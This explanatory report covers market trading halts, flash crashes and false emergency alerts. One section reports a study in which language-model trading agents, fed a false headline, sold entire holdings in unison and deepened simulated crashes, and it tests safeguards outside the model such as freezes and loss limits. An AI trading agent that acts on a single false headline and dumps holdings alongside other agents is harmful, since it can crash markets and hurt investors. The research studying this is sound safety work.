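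### Korea in 2026

Korea has had far more halts to study. When Im warned on 23 September that sharp swings could return, the KOSPI's count of sidecars stood at 49 and had not risen that month. The swings returned in the autumn, and by 25 November there had been 62 sidecars, compared with 60 in the previous 24 years combined, according to Edaily's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). On 4 December the KOSPI opened almost 2% higher, but the exchange later suspended program selling on both the KOSPI and the smaller Kosdaq market, according to Edaily's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026), which brought the KOSPI total to at least 63.

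These totals include rises as well as falls. On 24 November, for example, the exchange suspended program buying after the KOSPI jumped by more than 5% on news that Jensen Huang was returning to lead the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026). The sidecar of 30 October was the year's 28th on the selling side, according to NewsTomato's *코스피 4%대 급락에 매도 사이드카* (2026). Since the exchange had imposed at least 50 in total by then, at least 22 must have followed sharp rises. The total therefore shows how volatile the market was rather than how many selling rushes occurred.

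The exchange also imposed ten circuit breakers by 6 November, which allows a rough check on the complaint that sidecars fail to stop a fall. At most nine of the circuit breakers had occurred by 30 October, so at least 19 of the 28 sell-side sidecars were not followed by one. On the two days in late July that prompted much of the criticism, both sidecars were followed by a full halt. The lower overall rate doesn't show that sidecars work, because many falls of 5% would stop short of 8% without any intervention.

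The timing on 29 July casts doubt on one of the critics' explanations. The exchange suspended program selling at about 10:55 am, when the KOSPI was down more than 4.5% (The Korea Times, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp decline*, 2026). It triggered the circuit breaker at 12:31 pm, after a fall of more than 8% (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The flood of delayed orders that critics fear should have arrived at about 11:00 am, an hour and a half before the circuit breaker, so it may have added to the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it.

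A simpler explanation is that many sellers were placing ordinary orders, which a sidecar does not restrict. The Korea Times attributed the decline to private investors selling shares in large companies such as the chipmaker SK hynix because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off. Korea introduced the sidecar in 1996 to keep sharp moves in futures from spreading to shares through program trading, and it can do little about a fall that starts with ordinary shareholders.

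On 6 November the fall was even faster. According to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), trading stopped at 9:03 am, just after the opening, with the KOSPI down by more than 8% following heavy overnight losses in American technology shares. Traders had almost no time to see the index approach the limit and sell before the halt. Some may have placed orders before the opening because they expected a halt, but the American losses were reason enough to sell.

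The news behind these falls supports Shin Se-don's view, quoted by Lee, that an overheated market was due for a correction, but it does not show whether the rules work. Prices may have been bound to fall, and a five-minute pause may still have been useless or made them fall faster. Both claims could be true, although people in the dispute tend to present them as alternatives.

The exchange's records could help show whether fear of a sidecar speeds up selling, because a sell-side sidecar stops program traders but not private investors. If it does, program traders should speed up their selling more than private investors as futures approach a 5% fall, and the gap should be smaller at other levels. If both groups speed up equally, news or general alarm is the likelier cause. A similar comparison for rises would test the prediction that prices are not drawn towards a halt when they are rising.

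### Other ways to slow a market

The United States had sidecars too, but abolished them in 1999. According to Lee, the Securities and Exchange Commission had found that trading halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which buying and selling reveal what shares are worth. The country now uses circuit breakers for the whole market and a separate system for sharp moves in single shares.

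Hong Kong's exchange uses a price band for major shares. If a trade would take place too far from the price five minutes earlier, the exchange allows trades only within a set range for the next five minutes. This differs from a circuit breaker in two ways that should weaken the magnet effect. Investors can still sell during the intervention, as long as someone will buy within the range, so they have less to fear from it. The limit also moves with the market, so a slow fall may never trigger it and traders can't plan all morning around a single price.

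A band can still trap sellers. If everyone thinks a share is worth less than the bottom of the range, nobody will buy, and for five minutes the band works much like a halt. Chen and colleagues suggest in the draft that price limits, bans on betting against shares and other restrictions can also make investors unwilling to hold risky positions, which affects prices in similar ways. A band should therefore reduce the incentive to sell early, mainly because the restriction is short and partial, but it will not remove it.

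Another option is to adjust the trigger to the market's usual volatility. Suppose daily price changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, with 250 trading days a year. If the standard deviation is 1%, the market will almost never end a day down 5% or more. At 2%, this happens once or twice a year, and at 3% about 12 times. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but a fixed trigger that was rarely reached can still be reached often once volatility rises. Korea has used its current sidecar rules since 2001, so higher volatility alone could account for much of this year's record.

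If the trigger were always 2.5 standard deviations, it would be 5% when the standard deviation was 2%, and 7.5% when it was 3%. If returns followed a bell curve, halts would be equally rare in both markets. But investors in the more volatile market could lose more before the exchange halted trading. Lenders do not become more patient when markets are volatile, so a fall of 7% might force many indebted investors to sell before the market reached the 7.5% trigger. If the exchange published the formula, traders could also calculate the trigger and would still know what level to sell ahead of.

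Hui Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look beyond price for more direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. One sign might be that buyers have disappeared, or that the gap between buying and selling prices is unusually wide. A rule of this kind would avoid stopping a market that was falling for good reasons. It would also require a judgement, which an exchange could leave to officials or to an AI system trained on past crises.

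Traders would have to guess the chance of such a halt, and the formula would apply to their guess. Some would guess too high and sell when no halt was coming. Investors would also learn more from a halt than they do now. When the S&P 500 falls 7%, everyone already knows the price, and the halt adds no news. But if an exchange stops trading because it has concluded that the market is no longer working, investors learn of that conclusion during the pause and may want to sell as soon as it ends.

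## Automated traders and flash crashes

A market can behave as if everyone in it were frightened even when computer programs do much of the trading. This can happen when many programs respond to the same signal in the same way, or when one program's sales trigger sales by another. These reactions contributed to a flash crash in the United States on 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The programs followed preset rules, and no language models were involved.

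### The crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets. An edited summary appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). That afternoon, investors were worried about European government debt, and buyers had become scarce. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth about $50,000 that tracks the S&P 500 index. By 2:30 pm, outstanding orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

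At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the company had taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using several programs combined with manual trading.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very fast and seldom hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 pm. Their buying and selling made up a third of all trading in those minutes. The extra volume made the fund company's program sell faster.

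Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute. The program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. (The figures are invented.)

By the end of 2:44 pm, the E-mini had fallen about 3% in four minutes. Then, in about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Orders to buy fell to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

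At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

The crash could happen without the fast traders changing their habits. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before. It identifies 16 high-frequency traders, whose combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The relationship between price changes and these traders' purchases and sales also stayed the same during the crash. Investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than others wanted to buy, a gap far larger than the fast traders' holdings ever were. The programs were keeping to their usual limits when they sold, though a person selling at such a moment might look panicked.

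The large order cannot explain the crash alone. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 pm, leaving about 40,000 that it sold in the next six minutes. Prices rose rapidly in those minutes even though it was selling faster than before, because buyers had returned. Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data firm Nanex thought it never demanded an immediate sale, whereas the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which demand immediate sale.

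The timing suggests that the pause helped, although a fall of more than 5% in under five minutes might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause took effect if filling waiting stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level) would have moved the E-mini more than six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter or cancel orders, and an auction then set the reopening price. This design also avoided some of the problems of longer halts, because five seconds is long enough for programs to adjust but too short to give most investors a reason to sell beforehand.

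In the share market, many firms' own programs paused trading when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to resume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, so they took falling prices as evidence of danger, much as people on Oxford Street did when they saw others running. Many firms reduced their trading or withdrew. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Some shares sold for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from those of a few minutes earlier. The market never fell far enough to trigger a market-wide circuit breaker.

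### Hundreds of separate pauses in 2015

After the crash, American regulators and exchanges introduced pauses for individual securities. By 2015, a system called "limit up-limit down" set these pauses by fixed rules, without AI. A large company's shares could not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over roughly the previous five minutes, or 10% during the first 15 minutes of the day. If the price stayed at the limit for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security stopped for at least five minutes.

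On 24 August 2015, American markets opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), baskets of investments that trade like shares, fell especially steeply. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), a study by SEC staff, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused at least once, and many paused repeatedly. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* cites another SEC count of 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a slightly wider category than ETFs, for an average of more than three halts per affected product.

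A pause in one security can make another harder to trade. Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but this becomes risky when the ETF or its holdings have stopped trading. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that exchanges also added to the confusion by using different methods to set reopening prices and handle waiting orders. Some securities paused again within a minute of reopening.

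The trade body had an interest in blaming the exchanges' rules rather than the funds, and the evidence for its explanation is incomplete. InvestmentNews reported that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index was extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of ETFs with the largest surges in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. A similar comparison for the loss of buy and sell orders gave a ratio of five. But they measured volume over the first hour, and most of the first pauses came within 15 minutes, so some of the surge may have followed the pauses. They did not test whether one pause caused another.

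The evidence is clearer that delayed stock openings kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering. By 9:35 am, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to the SEC summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The official index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so it showed a fall of at most 5.2%, while the largest ETF tracking it fell 7.8%. The circuit breaker relied on the official index and required a 7% fall.

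In January 2017 the SEC approved an amendment to coordinate the reopening of paused securities (Federal Register, 2017). Under the amendment, other exchanges cannot resume trading a security until its main exchange has reopened it (Markets Media).

### What language-model traders did

The automated traders of 2010 reacted mainly to prices and volume. Language-model agents can also react to news, and many of them may use the same model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, rated 15 published designs for such agents. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Code had been released for seven of the designs, but none of that code enforced a loss limit or a holdings cap independently of the model.

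Wang and Saxena asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what to do with 300 shares in various situations, without putting these designs into a market. Some prompts included a false headline saying the company was under investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini chose to sell every time the headline appeared, and Luna did so 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

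The models differed more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if they had lost value.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one share worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares. It made a decision every four minutes, about as long as one of the published designs took, according to the probabilities the researchers had measured. Other traders, who knew the true value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

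This rule shows why speed mattered. If someone sells steadily, the price stops falling when these buyers can absorb the sales. The fall in dollars is then

shares sold per second ÷ 80

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should lower the price by about $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%. Four hundred agents together held the same number of shares, and the headline reached 14 in 15 of them. If those agents sold their 112,000 shares over four minutes, or 467 a second, the price should fall by about $5.80. The simulated fall was larger, about 9.6%, because the agents sold in large blocks and each sale moved the price more as the market became volatile.

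Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, regardless of the model. With DeepSeek agents, it caused one in 92% of runs with 200 agents but only 2% with 100. As in Granovetter's crowds, the outcome changed sharply within a narrow range, here in the number of agents.

Agents could also worsen a crash they had not started. The researchers simulated a large outside sale that lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall deepened to 17.3%. It reached 35.9% when DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes. Luna agents made no difference because they did not sell in response to prices.

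Mixing the three models did not prevent the headline from causing a crash. Giving agents different schedules, with gaps between decisions ranging from one to ten minutes, helped more. With these schedules, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, but 600 still did so in 97%. Giving the agents different investing styles also raised the number needed for a crash, but Luna agents told to follow price trends began selling as prices fell.

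Other research suggests that seemingly independent agents can respond alike. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters provided only about as much independent information as 1.4 forecasters. They also cite a simulation in which more capable models acted more alike after reading the same misleading commentary, so better models may not make agents' responses less alike.

### Could AI traders calm a market?

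Agents that buy when prices fall could in principle dampen swings. The closest evidence for this in Wang and Saxena's study is Gemini's willingness to buy cheap shares, but 400 Gemini agents slightly deepened the 2010-sized crash, from 9.2% to 10.8%. An agent that buys early may sell once the purchase loses money, much as the fast traders in 2010 bought contracts and soon sold many of them.

Mixing the three models limited the same crash to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, but this was still worse than having no agents. Gerig and Murphy cite evidence that older automated traders can either reduce or increase volatility under stress. The case that language-model agents have a calming influence therefore remains mostly theoretical.

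### Safeguards outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested several safeguards with 400 agents. The table shows the average deepest fall for agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions.

| Safeguard | False headline | Outside sale over ten minutes | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause (limit up-limit down) | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
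| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit and cap on holdings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Ten-minute freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze, loss limit and cap together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its limits follow the average price over five minutes, and the agents sold over four minutes, so the limits moved down with the price. The freeze reacts to the fall within a single minute and stops the agents' new orders. Neither the freeze nor the loss limit depends on an answer from the language model, so a slow model or a misleading headline cannot disable them.

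In the table, an agent that has lost 3% stops trading and keeps its shares. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss rule that sold the shares at that 3% limit, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits, which led to more sales. The freeze did not prevent this, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. Ordinary investors' stop-loss orders also added to the fall in some securities in 2010.

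A more sensitive freeze produces more false alarms. Wang and Saxena first set the freeze to start when the price fell within one minute by more than three standard deviations of its usual one-minute movements. In a calm hour, DeepSeek agents set it off 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. Since each freeze lasts ten minutes, the Gemini agents would be unable to trade for about 24 minutes of that hour. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the averages dropped to 0.2 and 1.5. The less sensitive freeze, combined with the loss limit, still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

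### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated agents mostly drew their decisions from a table of earlier answers. As a partial check, Luna made live decisions after the headline in 10,003 separate calls. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine runs out of ten, the same rate as with the table. The table is therefore less likely to have caused the result, but a complete trading system with several sources of information might still behave differently.

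A greater weakness of the simulation is that the other traders always know the share is worth $100 and keep buying however far the price falls. In 2010, buyers withdrew because they did not know what was happening. Freezing the agents works well in the simulation partly because the agents are mostly sellers and someone else is always willing to buy. If the frozen agents were the main buyers, the freeze could have the same effect as the firms' private pauses in 2010. A deployer therefore needs to know whether its agents usually buy or sell before deciding when to stop them.

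Nobody in the simulation tries to sell before the freeze, so it cannot show whether the safeguard would create a magnet effect. It also cannot give the probability of a real crash, which depends on how many agents hold the same share, which models they use and how easily buyers can absorb their sales. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That number of agents is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026, but only some of those accounts would hold any one share.

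### Regulators' proposals in 2026

In April the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was waiting to see what AI would do. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank was already running simulations, and further tests would focus on "herding".

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to learn which features of agents cause herding.

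Breeden raised three possible responses as ideas for study, not firm proposals. Regulators could check whether markets are resilient enough to cope with AI agents. Designers could include public policy goals among the agents' objectives. Authorities could introduce circuit breakers or kill switches to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, still described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

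Some of the necessary rules already exist for conventional trading programs. Wang and Saxena point out that American brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that European firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. The same controls could apply to language-model agents. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions among AI traders.

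Simulations might help authorities choose an intervention as well as study the risk. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had language models choose whether to limit a simulated crash by making indebted investors sell some holdings beforehand or by placing a large standing buy order. In 24 simulated markets, one model's choices were on average 57% closer to the best available result when it could first experiment on a copy of the market. That copy worked almost exactly like the market in which the researchers scored the choice, whereas a central bank's copy of a real market would be much less accurate.

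A kill switch that stopped only AI agents would leave private investors free to sell, as Korea's sidecar does. It would also stop any agents that were buying. The authorities could use it only if they knew which orders came from AI.

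## Emergency alerts and automated false alarms

Emergency alerts are meant to make people act at once, unlike trading halts, which stop them from acting. But people who get a warning tend to spend the first minutes finding out whether it is real and what others are doing about it. This delay limits the damage from a false alarm but leaves less time to respond when the danger is real.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

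The disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who reviewed several decades of studies in 1990, described the response to a warning as a series of steps. People have to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them. They also check it against other sources, often more than once, before they act. Someone can get stuck at any step. A woman who believes a flood warning but thinks her street is too high to flood will not leave just because the siren gets louder. A map of the area at risk might change her mind.

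Small losses at each step add up. Suppose 90% of people get through each of six steps, counting the checking and the action itself. Only 53% will then complete all six (0.9^6). (The 90% is invented.)

In Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's Protective Action Decision Model, people who receive a warning try to work out whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, and whether it would be worth the trouble. They base their answers on the warning, what they can see or smell, and how other people behave. A person may therefore believe a warning and still do nothing because no action seems likely to help.

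People delay more often than they flee because answering these questions takes time. Most of the alarms they have heard were tests, faults or cooking smoke, so it makes sense to look for a second sign. Disaster researchers call this checking "milling". Many people also want to find their families before leaving, as Sime's study of Summerland showed. People run straight away mainly when the answer seems obvious, for example because a crowd is already running.

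A loud warning that comes only seconds ahead may shorten the milling. In June 2026, Android phones in Venezuela sounded an alarm before the shaking from two powerful earthquakes arrived. *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), an interview published by Harvard's earth science department, describes videos of people looking down at their phones and then rushing outside. In some, the shaking began 20 or 30 seconds after the alert. These videos are weak evidence of how many people reacted, because someone who ignored the alert had less reason to post one. The scientist interviewed, Mostafa Mousavi, also works on the alert system.

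### How Hawaii sent a false missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, a false alert that did not involve AI warned people in Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile. It told them to seek shelter immediately and said this was not a drill. Tension between the United States and North Korea was high, and Hawaii had been practising for such an attack.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) sets out the findings of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The night supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency decided to run an unannounced drill during the shift change. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing night staff, so nobody was supervising the day staff when it began.

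At 8:05 am the night supervisor phoned the day-shift officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill", which was not in the drill script. The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise", and believing the attack was real. The FCC could not fully assess this account because the officer refused to speak to it.

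The officer chose a live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. The software displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes. A clearer prompt would help someone who had picked the wrong template, but not someone who believed a missile was coming. Requiring a colleague's approval probably would have helped, because other officers in the room had understood that it was an exercise.

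The agency knew of its mistake within two minutes. It took another 36 to correct it on people's phones.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The director confirms to Pacific Command that there has been no launch |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission, which neither recalls the alert nor sends an all-clear |
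| 8:13–8:26 | Staff contact counties and broadcasters, while calls from the public clog the agency's phone lines |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 | The governor shares it, after a delay because he did not know his Twitter password |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | Staff call the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which quickly agrees on the type of message |
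| 8:31 | An official logs in and writes the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends it to phones, television and radio |

The agency had never planned for a false alert, so its staff had to work out how to correct one while the public waited. Afterwards, the agency wrote a correction template and began requiring two officers to approve every alert and test.

### What people in Hawaii did

*Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most looked for more information instead of seeking shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They checked news sites and social media, and watched what other people were doing. Some had become fatalistic.

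*The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) analysed media interviews with 207 recipients. It counted 136 people who took protective action and only 16 who did nothing, and estimated that 64 never tried to verify the alert. But "protective action" included phoning or texting others, packing supplies and gathering the family. Only 70 mentions were of people sheltering where they were, heading indoors or trying to reach shelter elsewhere. If each mention refers to a different person, about a third of the interviewees sought shelter, which is compatible with the survey, although the count of 136 gives a different impression.

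Neither sample represents the population. People with strong feelings about the alert were more likely to volunteer for a survey, and journalists prefer dramatic stories. Even so, the interviews illustrate most of the steps that warning research describes. Thirty-six people found the alert believable because of the tension with North Korea. Sixteen listened for sirens, and four did nothing because they heard none. Seven took no action because they thought nothing could be done, and 18 did not know where to shelter.

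Fear was common. Fifty-one interviewees described themselves as fearful and 21 as panicked, and 25 had seen others running. These figures give some support to the expectation of panic, although running towards a building was a reasonable response to the message.

Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) found a similar mixture of fear and checking on Twitter when they sorted 14,530 tweets by theme in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, shared it, asked whether it was real, and expressed fear. In the 38 minutes after the correction, they also blamed the authorities, doubted future alerts and complained that they had not known how to shelter from a missile. The researchers did not report how common each theme was. They selected tweets by keyword, so some of the writers were probably far from Hawaii.

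The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver studied 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people, most of them probably Hawaii residents (UC Irvine, 2019). The anxiety expressed in the tweets rose 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear, or about 9% over the whole 38 minutes. A missile would have struck within 12 to 15 minutes, so people stayed anxious well after it should have landed, and cancelling the threat did not calm everyone.

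For some users, anxiety remained high for at least two days. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the users who had been least anxious before the alert took about 41 hours to settle, the middle group took about 23 hours, and the most anxious settled almost at once. A deployer monitoring only people who were already anxious would have missed the longest reactions. Tweets record only what people chose to express and cannot be used to estimate how many developed a lasting disorder.

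In *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert*, Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues (2019) surveyed 209 residents of Oahu, Hawaii's most populous island. Those whom the alert had made more anxious were more likely to write and practise an emergency plan afterwards. But the study used a convenience sample, and people who worry more may also be more likely to plan anyway.

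### Automated false alarms in 2025

In Hawaii, a person decided to send the alert and software sent it, but in the following cases software chose the recipients or detected the danger itself.

On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, county officials tried to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, but it went to nearly 10 million residents across the county. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), software from Genasys failed to pass on the outline of the evacuation area and did not warn the operators that it was missing. Genasys suspected a network fault. The failure involved ordinary software, not AI.

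The county cancelled the alert in under three minutes and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later, but some phones kept receiving old warnings for days. Los Angeles County (2025) attributed these "echo" alerts, in its response to Congress, to mobile network equipment coming back online after losing power. Garcia's report later attributed them to network overload, alerts that stayed active too long, and a lack of unique message identifiers, and rejected damaged phone masts as the cause. The false warnings arrived among real ones, so residents had to work out which applied to them while fires were still spreading.

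On 14 February 2025, Google's Android system sent two alerts to people in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro about an earthquake off the coast of Brazil. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that Brazil's seismographic network recorded nothing, although it can register tremors below magnitude two. The network's coordinator suspected that Google had not calibrated the system properly for Brazil. The alerts mainly gave people a fright in the early hours, and Google apologised.

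Google's earthquake alert system uses the motion sensors in phones. When many stationary phones in one area shake in a way that suggests an earthquake, a server estimates the location and magnitude and warns people farther away. According to The Decoder, the system relied on conventional signal-processing rules, and Google was only beginning to add AI models. A geophysicist quoted by Brasil de Fato (2025) nevertheless treated the false alarm as a failure of AI and wanted a person to review such alerts.

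Google's Android earthquake warning system uses phones as sensors, and its alerts make phones vibrate, which can create an unusually direct feedback loop. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* reports that one of the system's earlier false alarms began when a different warning system made many phones vibrate. Vibrations from Google's own weaker alerts also interfered with its detection of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, when the system failed to warn people properly.

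The US ShakeAlert system uses dedicated seismometers, but on 4 December 2025 it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. Phones hundreds of miles away buzzed with instructions to drop and hold on, according to Graff's *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025). Staff who monitor the system around the clock checked the data and withdrew the report. It was probably the first entirely false earthquake report the US Geological Survey had issued, according to Reuters' *Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* (2025).

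USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five stations. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault, one had a broken seismometer, and one picked up urban noise. Software safeguards failed to filter out the combined signal. The explanation does not mention AI. The recorded consequences were alarm and demands for answers from California lawmakers.

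In October 2025, an AI system that scans camera images for guns mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to The Baltimore Banner, several police officers arrived minutes later, pointed their guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only the packet. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that school safety officials had quickly determined that there was no weapon.

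The school district and Omnilert, the company behind the system, said the technology had worked as intended. That is defensible if its task was only to send suspicious images to a person. But the people in charge of the whole procedure let an armed response continue after a human reviewer had ruled out a gun. The student might have been shot because of a sudden movement.

Systems can also miss real weapons. In April 2024 a student carried a gun through metal detectors at a Dallas school and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police blamed human error for the missed gun. Education Week (2026) recounts both cases and reports that US states are promoting AI weapon detection for schools despite such errors.

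### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

A detector can be extremely accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it checks one million events a day, such as people walking past a camera, and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. That produces ten false alarms a day. If a real threat appears once in 100 days and the detector catches 95% of them, then

false alarms per real detection = (10 × 100) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1,050

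The detector classifies 99.999% of harmless events correctly, yet fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. Harmless events are so much more common than real threats that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones. The next table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Change | False alarms in 100 days | Average real detections in 100 days | False alarms per real detection |
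|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.95 | About 1,050 |
| Detector catches every threat | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Detector makes a tenth as many false alarms | 100 | 0.95 | About 105 |
| Real threats are ten times as common | 1,000 | 9.5 | About 105 |
| A person reviews each alarm | 10 | 0.86 | About 12 |

In the last row, the reviewer approves 1% of false alarms and 90% of real ones. Review therefore helps far more than improving the catch rate, although the reviewer also rejects 10% of real alarms. This result depends on reviewers staying alert after dismissing hundreds of consecutive false alarms, which is hard to do.

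The same reasoning explains how Android's earthquake alerts can be reliable worldwide and still be doubtful in Brazil. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* reports only three false positives, two of them caused by thunderstorms, among about 1,300 events that triggered alerts. But places with many earthquakes weigh most heavily in that average. As an invented example, suppose two regions each get one false alert every five years. If one also gets 50 real alerts a year, only 0.4% of its alerts are false. If the other gets one real alert every 50 years, ten of every 11 are false. A deployer should therefore estimate the share of false alarms separately for each place.

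Requiring several sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but only if the sensors fail independently. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reports that ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors. If each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at a given moment, the chance that four chosen sensors would all be wrong would be one in a trillion. If three of them shared a communications link that failed one time in 1,000, the chance would rise to one in a million. In Nevada, three of the five false readings came from such a shared fault.

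A person can review an alarm before it goes out only if there is enough time. In Hawaii, a second officer could have checked the missile alert and still left people about ten minutes to shelter. Earthquakes allow much less time. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), an account by one of the system's engineers, reports that people who felt moderate to strong shaking in a Turkish earthquake in April 2025 had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning. A 20-second review would have taken all of that time. For such alerts, the safeguards have to be in the software, and people can only help correct mistakes afterward.

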